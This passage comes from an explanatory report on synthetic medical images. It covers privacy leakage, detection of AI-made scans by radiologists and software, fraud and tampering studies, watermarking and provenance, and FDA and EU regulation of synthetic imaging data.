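Even a result at chance level would be ambiguous, because a generator that produced random noise would also score at chance. FFA Sora might be showing the right disease in an unrecognisable eye, as Wu and colleagues hope, or it might be getting the disease wrong.

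The more serious problem is that the test used the wrong videos. FFA Sora never trained on the test patients' angiograms, so it could not have memorised them. The patients at risk are those in the 2,851 training videos, and the test did not check for copies of those. A program that replayed a random training video for every report would pass, with recall near chance, even though it exposed a real patient each time.

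It is hard to guess whether FFA Sora copies its training videos. Its training set is small, and Scardace and colleagues report that models guided by an input such as text memorise more than unguided models. But its main network trained for only 50,000 steps. If each step used one video, that is about 18 passes through the training set, compared with 3,000 in Dar and colleagues' experiment on the number of X-rays.

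A proper test would compare each generated video with the training videos and with an equal number of videos from other patients. If the closest training video were usually much more similar to the generated one than the closest video from other patients, the model would be copying. Such a search is feasible. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) compared 38,000 synthetic CT slices with two sets of 200,000 real ones.

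### Differential privacy

Checking for copies can only find the leaks that someone thought to look for. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can affect the generator. During training, the program caps each image's influence on the network's weights and adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. For every set $S$ of possible results, the guarantee is

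$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\delta$ is ignored, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training set can become at most 73% sure when $\varepsilon$ is 1. The flow-matching team's private generator in the lung CT competition had an $\varepsilon$ of 5.64, which raises the limit to 99.6%.

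Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit. In the competition, differential privacy reduced the attack's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.69 and left FID about the same (0.339 without it and 0.329 with it). But the teams did not know which slices came from the same patient, so the guarantee can only have covered single slices. At about 67 slices per patient (10,000 slices from 149 patients), the formal guarantee for a whole patient is practically worthless.

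Protecting privacy often causes a larger loss than this. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) measured the loss on four image collections with an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Classification accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, and FID worsened by 1.4 to 13.7. The loss is probably greatest for rare diseases, because limiting what a generator can learn from each patient leaves it with little information about a disease that only a few patients have.

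### When is a synthetic scan personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, but calling a scan synthetic does not make it anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on the regulation, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

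Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant, though it need not be zero. The draft notes that people may be able to infer facts about an individual from synthetic data, and it lists membership inference as a possible breach of anonymity.

One of its tests is close to the idea behind differential privacy. The developer makes the synthetic data twice, once with a patient's record in the training set and once without it. If someone can infer a fact about the patient only from the version made with the record, the data relate to that patient. If they can infer it equally well from both versions, the inference comes from general knowledge about similar people and does not make the data personal.

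A few traceable images can bring a whole collection under data protection law. The European Data Protection Board treats a dataset that mixes identifiable and anonymous data as personal data unless its holder handles the identifiable part separately. An attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person, but the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. A method that identifies one person correctly doesn't count if nobody can tell which identification is correct.

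Whether synthetic images protect privacy can also depend on who holds them. A hospital that still has the original scans could match a copied scan to its patient, while a university without them might have no realistic way to do so. If the hospital released the images publicly, it would have to consider everyone who might obtain them, possibly including criminals and its own rogue employees. The hospital also needs a legal basis for making the synthetic images, because training the generator uses real patients' data.

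## Can doctors or software recognise a fabricated scan?

Doctors often fail to recognise a fabricated scan. In the best-known test, radiologists who knew that some X-rays were fake judged about three in four correctly. In a later test with newer generators, radiologists caught fewer than half of the fakes. Detection software can do better, but its accuracy often drops when the images come from an unfamiliar generator or hospital. Confirmed crimes involving AI-made scans are still hard to find, so most of the harms researchers describe are still hypothetical.

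### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

The main study is *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman and colleagues), published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. The 17 radiologists who took part came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience. The study used 264 X-rays in two sets. The first had 77 real images of various parts of the body and 77 generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available through ChatGPT. The second had 55 real chest X-rays and 55 generated by RoentGen, the predecessor of RoentGen-v2.

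The radiologists first rated the quality of a set of X-rays and diagnosed each one without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images. Press coverage gave this result as 41%, which is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were any fakes, not the share of fakes they caught. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere between about 22% and 64%. Still, the other ten each examined 77 fake X-rays and did not remark on them. Many had little reason to be suspicious, since 76% did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*).

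The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic X-rays, according to JUCM, a journal for urgent-care doctors. A doctor who believes a synthetic X-ray is real will therefore usually diagnose whatever the forger wanted it to show.

The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to pick those out. Average accuracy was 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. For the RoentGen set, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, lists a range of 62% to 78%. However, the paper's abstract reports 62% to 78% as the 95% confidence interval for the average, so individual scores may have varied more widely.

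The radiologists also mistook real X-rays for fakes. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If that rate holds for the GPT-4o set, the radiologists must have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake to reach 75% accuracy.

Four language models that can read images did the same task. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen set, the four scored between 52% and 89%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% there, so it may have been better at recognising its own images than synthetic X-rays in general. No model identified every fake in either set.

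Radiologists with more years of experience or more familiarity with AI were no more accurate than the others. Specialists in bones and joints did significantly better than the rest, probably because many of the clues were in the bones. The radiologists most often mentioned overly smooth bones with an outer layer of even thickness (47% of cases), evenly distributed grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman also describes spines that are too straight, lungs that are too symmetrical, and clean fractures that often break only one side of the bone. These clues are useful for images like those in the study, which ran from April to August 2025, but newer generators may not produce them.

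### Newer generators

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Each made chest X-rays showing disease, either from a written description alone or from the description and a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays one at a time.

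They caught 45% of the synthetic X-rays and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones fake. They caught 56% of the synthetic X-rays made from text alone, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray, and 30% of those the OpenAI model made from a real X-ray. A real starting image supplies believable anatomy and grain, so the generator only has to add the disease. Wang and colleagues warn that people could use this method to turn their own healthy X-rays into apparent evidence of illness.

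The radiologists' results varied widely. Of the 320 images that the OpenAI model based on real X-rays, the radiologist with four years of experience caught 15. The other three, with 13 to 20 years, each caught between 95 and 146. This seems to conflict with the finding that experience makes no difference, but four people are too few to tell. The radiologist who caught 15 may have been more reluctant to call an image fake.

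The radiologists did much better when they could compare images side by side. Shown the fakes they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake 79% of the time when the OpenAI model had made it and 84% when the Google model had. But they knew that one image in each pair was fake, and a doctor or an insurer rarely has a matching real scan for comparison.

Both studies probably overstate how vigilant radiologists would be at work. Synthetic images made up half of the set in Tordjman and colleagues' study and 80% in Wang and colleagues' study, and the radiologists in both were looking for fakes. In a clinic, where nearly every scan is real, they would be looking for disease.

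### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate reader would be a poor guard against fabricated scans if such scans are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of scans that are fabricated, $s$ the share of fabricated scans that the reader catches, and $c$ the share of real scans that the reader accepts. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that one scan in 1,000 is fabricated and $s$ and $c$ are both 75%, in line with the radiologists' average accuracy on the GPT-4o set. Among 100,000 scans, the reader would catch 75 of the 100 fabricated ones but would also flag 24,975 real ones. About 0.3% of the flagged scans would be fabricated.

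If 100 of about 100,000 scans were fake, a reader with the detection rates in Wang and colleagues' study would catch only 45 of the fakes and would also flag about 7,600 real scans, so 0.6% of the flagged scans would be fake. For half of the flagged scans to be fake, a reader who catches 75% of fakes could flag no more than about one real scan in 1,300.

The test is more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose an insurer checks only claims that look odd for other reasons, and one in five of these includes a fabricated scan. With the same 75% accuracy, 43% of the scans it flags would be fabricated. A flag would then justify asking the hospital for the original scan, but not rejecting the claim.

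### Detection software and unfamiliar images

Software could screen far more images than radiologists can, but it tends to learn the marks of the generator in its training data. In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors trained on CT images from a single generator. All six existing detectors in the comparison were at least 99.7% accurate on new images from that generator. On images from nine other generators, their average accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

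Some of these failures occurred because the detector's cut-off, the suspicion score above which it labels an image fake, was in the wrong place. On images from one unfamiliar generator, the best of the six detectors was right only 54% of the time, even though it gave most of the fakes higher scores than the real scans. A user could move the cut-off, but only with sample images from that generator, which a forger is unlikely to supply.

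Li and colleagues' own detector averaged about 96% on the nine unfamiliar generators, which suggests better designs can help. Other researchers should repeat the test, since the team chose both the images and the rival detectors. All the real scans came from one collection, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at another hospital.

False alarms can be very common when a detector is used at a new hospital. The chest X-ray detector that Shahriyar and colleagues built wrongly flagged most of the real X-rays from Indiana University. A second version, which used features from a medical image model, flagged 15.9% of them, still more than three times the intended rate of 5%.

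Ordinary file compression also caused errors. When Shahriyar and colleagues saved the X-rays as moderately compressed JPEG files, the original detector flagged 82% of the real ones as synthetic. Resetting the cut-off for compressed images reduced false alarms to 6.5%, but the detector then caught only 49% of the synthetic X-rays. Training on compressed, shrunken and otherwise processed copies raised the share of these fakes that the detector caught by about 15 percentage points on average. Compression matters because people often send insurers and lawyers compressed copies instead of the hospital's original files.

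A mostly real scan may be harder for software to judge than an entirely synthetic one. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector to identify real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs in which an AI editor has added or removed a lesion. They assembled 30,000 real images and 60,000 altered ones for it.

In Shahriyar and colleagues' independent test, this detector called 59% of 300 real chest X-rays fake. It also accepted as real 42% of the synthetic X-rays from one generator and 17% of those from another. The test was partly unfair because the detector's developers had trained it to find local changes and the fake X-rays were synthetic throughout, but this doesn't excuse the false alarms on real X-rays.

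Chen and Feng's *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tries to fix such errors with a system that repeatedly revises its own detection procedure and keeps the changes that pass a test. The share of real images it correctly accepted rose from 60% to 80%, or to 91% when it also used stored cases. At 91%, it would still wrongly flag nearly one real image in ten. Its accuracy on unfamiliar generators rose from 77% to 89.5%.

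### Insurance and legal fraud

In the clearest documented case of fraud, a man in Shanghai used AI to forge medical documents and images and claimed that restaurants had given him food poisoning. He took 2,500 yuan (roughly $350) from two of them before police arrested him, according to *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The case shows that people will forge medical evidence with AI, but it doesn't show that a fake X-ray can pass a serious check, because food poisoning doesn't normally require a scan.

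No confirmed case of an insurer or court accepting an AI-made scan seems to be public, though a successful fraud would probably stay hidden. Warnings of such fraud are plausible. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that insurers already pay claims for damaged cars and homes based on submitted pictures. Tordjman warns that people could use fabricated fractures in lawsuits, and that patients with Munchausen syndrome, who feign illness, could use fake X-rays to convince their doctors.

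### Tampering with hospital records

An intruder who alters a scan in a hospital's computer system could cause more harm than a fraudulent claimant, because doctors would treat a patient based on the altered scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed early on that such changes could mislead specialists. They used a GAN to add lung cancer to some patients' CT scans and remove it from others', then asked three radiologists to diagnose the patients without telling them about the changes.

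The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a tumour added and found no cancer in 94% of those whose scans had a tumour removed. After the researchers explained the attack and showed them new scans, these figures fell to 60% and 87%. The second test had only five patients of each kind, and the paper gives slightly different percentages elsewhere. Still, the warning helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, perhaps because an added tumour gives a suspicious doctor something to examine.

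Screening software diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had a fake tumour added, and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours had been erased from their scans.

In a security test, Mirsky and colleagues also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network. Tampering was therefore feasible there, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using AI to change a patient's scan. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) lists misdiagnosis and cyberattacks as risks, but it describes Tordjman and colleagues' experiment, not an attack. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that criminals could also alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. Even a false threat could disrupt a hospital, because staff would have to check scans they could no longer trust.

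### Forged research images

Fake images in research are well documented and predate today's image generators. Many cases involve western blots, laboratory tests that show proteins as dark bands. Elisabeth Bik, who searches published papers for manipulated images, found a group of papers that seemed to reuse the same tadpole-shaped bands on identical backgrounds, according to The Scientist's *Data Integrity in Scientific Research*. She calls their source the "tadpole paper mill"; paper mills are businesses that sell fraudulent studies.

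Doubts about blots extend to commercial catalogues. Richardson (2026) reports that Thermo Fisher, which sells antibodies to laboratories, has added a notice to its product pages saying it is reviewing its blot images, including those from other companies. There is no sign that AI made these images.

Bik found the tadpole papers because their images repeated. An AI generator can make every image different, and she warns that current tools might miss such fakes entirely. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, published by Luo, Tang and colleagues in October 2026, supports her concern. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make altered copies of 52 real images from 16 published studies, so that each copy appeared to show a different result. Some of the images were blots, and the rest were photographs of tumours from animal experiments.

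Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers, then judged the 104 images. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about what guessing would give. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the real ones. The team had made an average of five to ten attempts at each forgery and kept only the convincing ones. The result therefore shows how well reviewers detect convincing forgeries, but not how often a forger would produce one. The study also tested only two kinds of research image, neither of them a patient's scan.

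Three commercial detectors did somewhat better on the whole, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.49. An earlier independent test, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025), had similarly uneven results. It tried three free detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones from older papers. One caught 96% of the fakes but flagged 46% of the real blots, while another caught only 19% of the fakes. If one blot in 100 were fake, about 2% of the blots the first detector flagged would be fake.

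If a journal relied on such a tool, most of the scientists it accused would be honest. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, an expert advises never basing a misconduct charge on a detector's result alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that journals ask for the original, uncropped images at submission and that reviewers look for biologically impossible results, such as a tumour that grows too fast.

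### Genuine scans dismissed as fake

As fakes become more common, an insurer or the other side in a lawsuit could also claim that a genuine scan is fabricated. There seems to be no public record of such a dispute, but the experiments show how easily an honest expert could support the claim. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones when the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. Patients with such devices are often seriously ill, so people with a strong case for treatment or compensation could be wrongly accused.

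Knowing that forgeries exist can make an expert too suspicious. In another part of Mirsky and colleagues' study, a radiologist looked for crude forgeries among 20 lung scans. The radiologist caught all ten forgeries but also called three of the ten genuine cancer scans fake. A patient whose genuine scan was called fake would need proof of where it came from, such as the hospital's original file or a digital signature from the scanner.

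## How are synthetic images tested, labelled and regulated?

The FDA and the EU regulate medical products by intended use, so the evidence a company needs depends on how it plans to use the synthetic images. Neither seems to have a single test that every synthetic image must pass.

The sFRC method from Kc and colleagues and the outlining test on OCT angiography both need a real scan of the same patient. When images depict no real patient, researchers have to compare whole collections of images instead.

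### Comparing the shapes in two collections

In November 2026, researchers from Virginia Tech and three other US universities published a new tool in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), meant to decide whether synthetic images can replace patients' scans when a company tests a new imaging device. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the tool combines statistics with computational topology and that the team tried it on synthetic and real mammograms at different radiation doses.

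Topology describes an image by features such as separate pieces and holes. In a typical analysis, software keeps only the pixels above a brightness threshold and counts the pieces and holes they form. It then lowers the threshold step by step and records when each feature appears and disappears. The microaneurysm used earlier to illustrate PSNR, a dot with a brightness of 200 on a background of 80, appears as a separate piece at 200 and merges into the background at 80. If a generator erases the dot, that long-lived piece is missing from the record, even though PSNR barely changes.

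The usual topological record leaves out where each feature lies. A generator could move a dot to the other side of the retina without changing the record. Topology can therefore help show that two collections contain similar structures, but not that a patient's synthetic angiogram has the leak in the right place.

One common way to turn such records into a statistical test is to shuffle the labels. *Monitoring 3D Lattice Structures in Additive Manufacturing Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) examines a test of this type for 3D-printed parts. For medical images, the program would measure the difference $T$ between the real and synthetic collections, then mix up the labels "real" and "synthetic" $B$ times and measure the difference $T_b$ each time:

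$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". If both collections come from the same source, $p$ falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms but not the chance of missing a real difference, which depends on the number of images and the size of the difference. Suppose 1% of real scans show a certain disease and the generator never produces it. A sample of 100 real scans has a 37% chance of containing no example, in which case no test can detect the omission.

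Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech and one of the tool's developers, wants trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. That is a much stronger requirement than having the synthetic and real collections look similar. The published announcement gives no error rates or numbers of mammograms, so it is better evidence that the approach is promising than that it is ready for any particular trial.

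Other work suggests that topology does pick up medically relevant structure. *Central Limit Theorems for Functionals of Persistence Diagrams* (2026) tested whether 40 images of breast cancer tissue fitted the pattern of a benign condition. The test rejected that fit for 37 images when it used separate pieces and for 31 when it used holes. All the images were real, however, and telling cancer from benign tissue may be easier than finding a generator's subtle mistakes. *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) found that topology could reveal differences that common scores missed, but the results varied widely from run to run on very small datasets.

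A different statistical test, described in William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025), found systematic differences between synthetic and real medical images. Its developers then designed a transformation that brings the synthetic images closer to the real ones. This could be useful, but if images are corrected until they pass a test, passing it is no longer independent evidence that they are good, so they would need to be checked by another method.

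### A scorecard instead of a pass mark

*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit built by FDA researchers that reports several kinds of quality separately. It measures how closely synthetic images match real ones and how varied they are. It also checks for implausible anatomy, missing patient information and differences in completeness between patient groups, and includes a documentation checklist.

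They tried it on three types of image. The table shows two of the scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity compares how image features are distributed in the real and synthetic collections. Overlap is the area the two collections share on a two-dimensional map of those features, divided by the total area they cover.

| Synthetic images | Cosine similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, coarsely trained diffusion model | 0.311 | 0.231 |
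| Tissue slides, fine-tuned diffusion model | 0.803 | 0.650 |
| Mammograms, GAN trained on Vietnamese scans | 0.784 | 0.410 |
| Mammograms, diffusion model trained on Swedish scans | 0.902 | 0.758 |
| Head CT with contrast agent, physics simulation | 0.032 | low |

The mammogram comparison used US scans as the reference. The models differed in both design and the source of their scans, so the diffusion model may have done better because of its design or because Swedish scans resemble American ones more closely. The head CT images came from simulating the scanner's physics on versions of one digital head. They covered only a small part of the variation in 1,800 real scans, so realistic physics does not guarantee a realistic range of patients.

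The toolkit also detected problems that an image score would not. In one set of synthetic tissue slides, about 44% of the accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real slides. If patients' ages were among the missing details, a company could not use the set to check whether its software works equally well for older and younger patients.

To check anatomy, the toolkit calculates the share of images that break at least one rule:

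$$V=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{r}\,(1-b_{jr})$$

$N$ is the number of images, and $b_{jr}$ is 1 if image $j$ breaks rule $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 for an image that breaks no rules and 0 otherwise, so $V$ is the share of images that break at least one rule. In the tissue test, 1% to 5% of images fell outside the real range on individual features, but the overall rate can be much higher. If six features each had a 3% violation rate, between 3% and 18% of images would break at least one rule, depending on how often the same images broke more than one.

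The rules in this test came from the range of values in just 16 real images. The test could flag a rare but genuine appearance as a fault and miss a false tumour with ordinary brightness and texture. Kahaki and colleagues set no universal pass mark because the right standard depends on the type of scan and its use. They are still studying whether better scores lead to better diagnostic software. Until they know, the scorecard is mainly useful for finding faults.

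### What the FDA requires

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when it is sold to make synthetic scans for patient care. Many imaging programs reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Clearance covers only the stated use. MRI Planner, for example, is cleared for X-ray treatment but not proton treatment.

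A company that offered synthetic angiograms as a replacement for the dye test would probably struggle to find a similar product, so it might face a fuller review. It would also have to answer the objection from Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA that generators should not be used where the input scan cannot determine the output. They recommend testing on the clinical task, with labels based on what later happened to the patients. They also warn that a change that improves performance on one task can reduce it on another, so a company that claims several uses needs to test each one.

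The FDA is more open to artificial images as supporting evidence for a device, within limits. It offers developers M-SYNTH, a collection of simulated mammograms. Software produced them by calculating how X-rays would pass through digital breasts, without using a generative model, so the true position and size of every lump are known. The images vary in breast density, lump size and density, and radiation dose, which ranges from 20% to 100% of the recommended level. A newer collection, T-SYNTH, has 9,000 simulated three-dimensional breast scans paired with ordinary mammograms.

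According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, developers can use M-SYNTH to train software or compare programs, but it "cannot fully replace real patient data" for evaluating mammography AI. If simulated lumps are slightly too easy to see, every program will score too high. The best program may still come first, but a claim based on those images that it finds 90% of cancers would overstate its accuracy.

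In its 2023 guidance on computer models, the FDA asks companies for more evidence when a wrong result could do more harm. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not those that only learn from data, such as GANs and diffusion models, so a company can't assume that a standard written for simulated mammograms will apply to mammograms generated by these models.

### What EU law requires

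The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. If doctors will use the output for such decisions, an independent body generally has to assess the software before it goes on sale, and the requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases. The maker also needs clinical evidence for the intended use. According to MedCity News (2026), an EU proposal to simplify the device rules, published in December 2025, acknowledges a role for evidence from computer simulations. The proposal did not itself change what companies must do.

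Under the AI Act, a medical device that contains AI and needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk. This category would include most software that makes synthetic scans for diagnosis. Makers of high-risk devices must also control the quality of their training and test data, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028.

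The Act also requires developers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, though generators already on sale by then may have slightly longer to comply. It doesn't apply to software that leaves its input substantially unchanged, so a program that lightly cleans up a noisy PET scan might be exempt, but one that turns a colour photograph into an angiogram almost certainly would not be. The Act also exempts systems built solely for research, which may include some generators behind public collections.

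Legal duties won't stop a forger, who can use a generator that adds no mark, but they could do more to prevent honest mistakes. In an interview with NIEHS, a US health research institute, the ethicist David Resnik says one of his two main concerns is that people will accidentally confuse synthetic data with real data.

### Recording where an image came from

Hospitals store most scans as DICOM files, which contain the image and fields for the patient, the scanner and the settings. One field records whether an image is "original" or "derived" from other images. A "derived" label doesn't identify synthetic scans, because ordinary processing, such as viewing a CT scan from a new angle, also produces derived images. Other fields can record the source images and what the software did. A newer field, called Synthetic Data, is for marking artificially made content.

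These fields help researchers exclude synthetic CT from a training set, but they prove only that a person or program entered a value. Anyone with suitable software can change "derived" to "original", and saving the scan as a JPEG or taking a screenshot removes the fields. A missing label is also weak evidence that a scan is real, since older software may never have filled it in.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. The scanner calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. RSNA reports a proposal to attach such signatures automatically at capture and link them to the technologist who took the image. A signature added inside the scanner would have exposed the tampering in Mirsky and colleagues' hospital test if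 someone had checked it, but one added later, in the hospital's archive, could have certified the altered scan.

The same problem arises if an intruder gets into the scanner or steals its key, because a false image then receives a valid signature. A genuine scan can also fail the check after routine handling, since removing a patient's name before sharing the file or compressing the image changes its contents. A hospital can sign the image and the patient details separately, which solves the problem of removing names but not that of compression. A signature on a synthetic angiogram would show which software made it, but not whether the leaks are real.

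An invisible watermark is part of the image, so it can survive a screenshot that strips out the file's fields. In a simple version, the generator makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker according to a secret pattern. Let $w_i$ be +1 or −1 for pixel $i$, $y_i$ the brightness of the marked image and $\bar y$ its average. The detector calculates

$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,(y_i-\bar y)$$

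$c$ is close to zero for an unmarked image and about 1 if the generator shifted every pixel by one brightness level out of 255. With 512 by 512 pixels and a typical brightness spread of 50 levels, the random error in $c$ is 50 ÷ 512, or about 0.1. A cut-off at 0.5 would then wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked image in a million. Software that tries to recognise fakes by their appearance does far worse, sometimes flagging a large share of real scans.

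Moving the image sideways by one pixel defeats this simple watermark, because the image no longer matches the pattern. Practical systems tolerate some cropping and compression, but a forger may still remove the mark by blurring the image or running it through another generator. Someone could also copy a watermark onto a genuine scan to make it look fake. A watermark is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that an image passed through a certain program. The lack of one is almost no evidence that an image is genuine, since many generators don't add watermarks.

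A valid signature from the scanner is the most useful of these records for an insurer or a court because it gives them direct evidence that a scan is real. It will be years before insurers and courts can reasonably demand one, since patients can't be blamed for scans taken on machines that didn't sign them.

### How much proof should each use need?

Supporters of synthetic data argue that requiring new patient trials for every device delays useful products and keeps data concentrated in a few hospitals. Gel and colleagues hope to shorten trials from years to months. Yalic's white paper for the industry group BDVA, *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, proposes shared benchmarks, clearer laws and supervised settings in which companies can test new methods. The European project SYNTHIA says on its *Lung Cancer* page that it plans to generate comparison groups for clinical trials, so that fewer patients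 would have to serve as controls.

In 2018, FDA researchers published VICTRE, a computer trial of breast imaging with 2,986 simulated women, which favoured three-dimensional mammograms over ordinary ones, as a trial in real patients had. A simulation can also image the same breast at five radiation doses, which would be unethical to do repeatedly to a patient. But VICTRE was based on physics, so its agreement with the patient trial only indirectly supports the use of images from generative models, whose mistakes are harder to trace.

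Drug regulators have also accepted some predictions as trial evidence. MedCity News reports that the European Medicines Agency has recognised a digital twin, a model that predicts how a patient would fare, as a main method of analysis in certain mid- and late-stage trials. Such a model can make a trial more precise, but real patients still receive the treatment. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) stresses that this is very different from a trial in which a model generates every patient and outcome, and argues that the evidence required should depend on the decision being made.

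Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard warn of "synthetic trust", unwarranted confidence in models trained on artificial data. According to *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, synthetic images are acceptable for training and stress tests, but claims about clinical performance should rest on data from real patients. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues call for standard quality tests and checks at outside hospitals before clinical use.

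A simple calculation supports caution when a company uses synthetic patients to estimate its device's accuracy. Suppose the device finds the disease in 90% of 60 real patients who have it. The 95% margin of error is about 7.6 percentage points. If a generator trained on those patients' images produces 6,000 synthetic patients, and the device again finds it in 90%, the usual formula gives a margin of 0.8 points. That smaller margin is misleading because the company has learned nothing new about real patients, so the true uncertainty is still at least 7.6 points.

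Supporters propose safeguards, but some are weak. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* recognises that statistical similarity is not enough for medical images and asks companies for blinded specialist reviews. Part of the review would test whether experts can tell synthetic images from real ones. Radiologists already miss many fakes, so a generator could pass this test with images that show the wrong disease. The other checks, for anatomical errors and misleading signs of disease, are more useful.

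A better test would repeat the analysis of completed trials with synthetic images and count how often the conclusion changes. The generator must not have been trained on the trial's own results, or its images would already reflect them. The test would also need many trials, because even if the synthetic and real versions agreed in all of 20 trials, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
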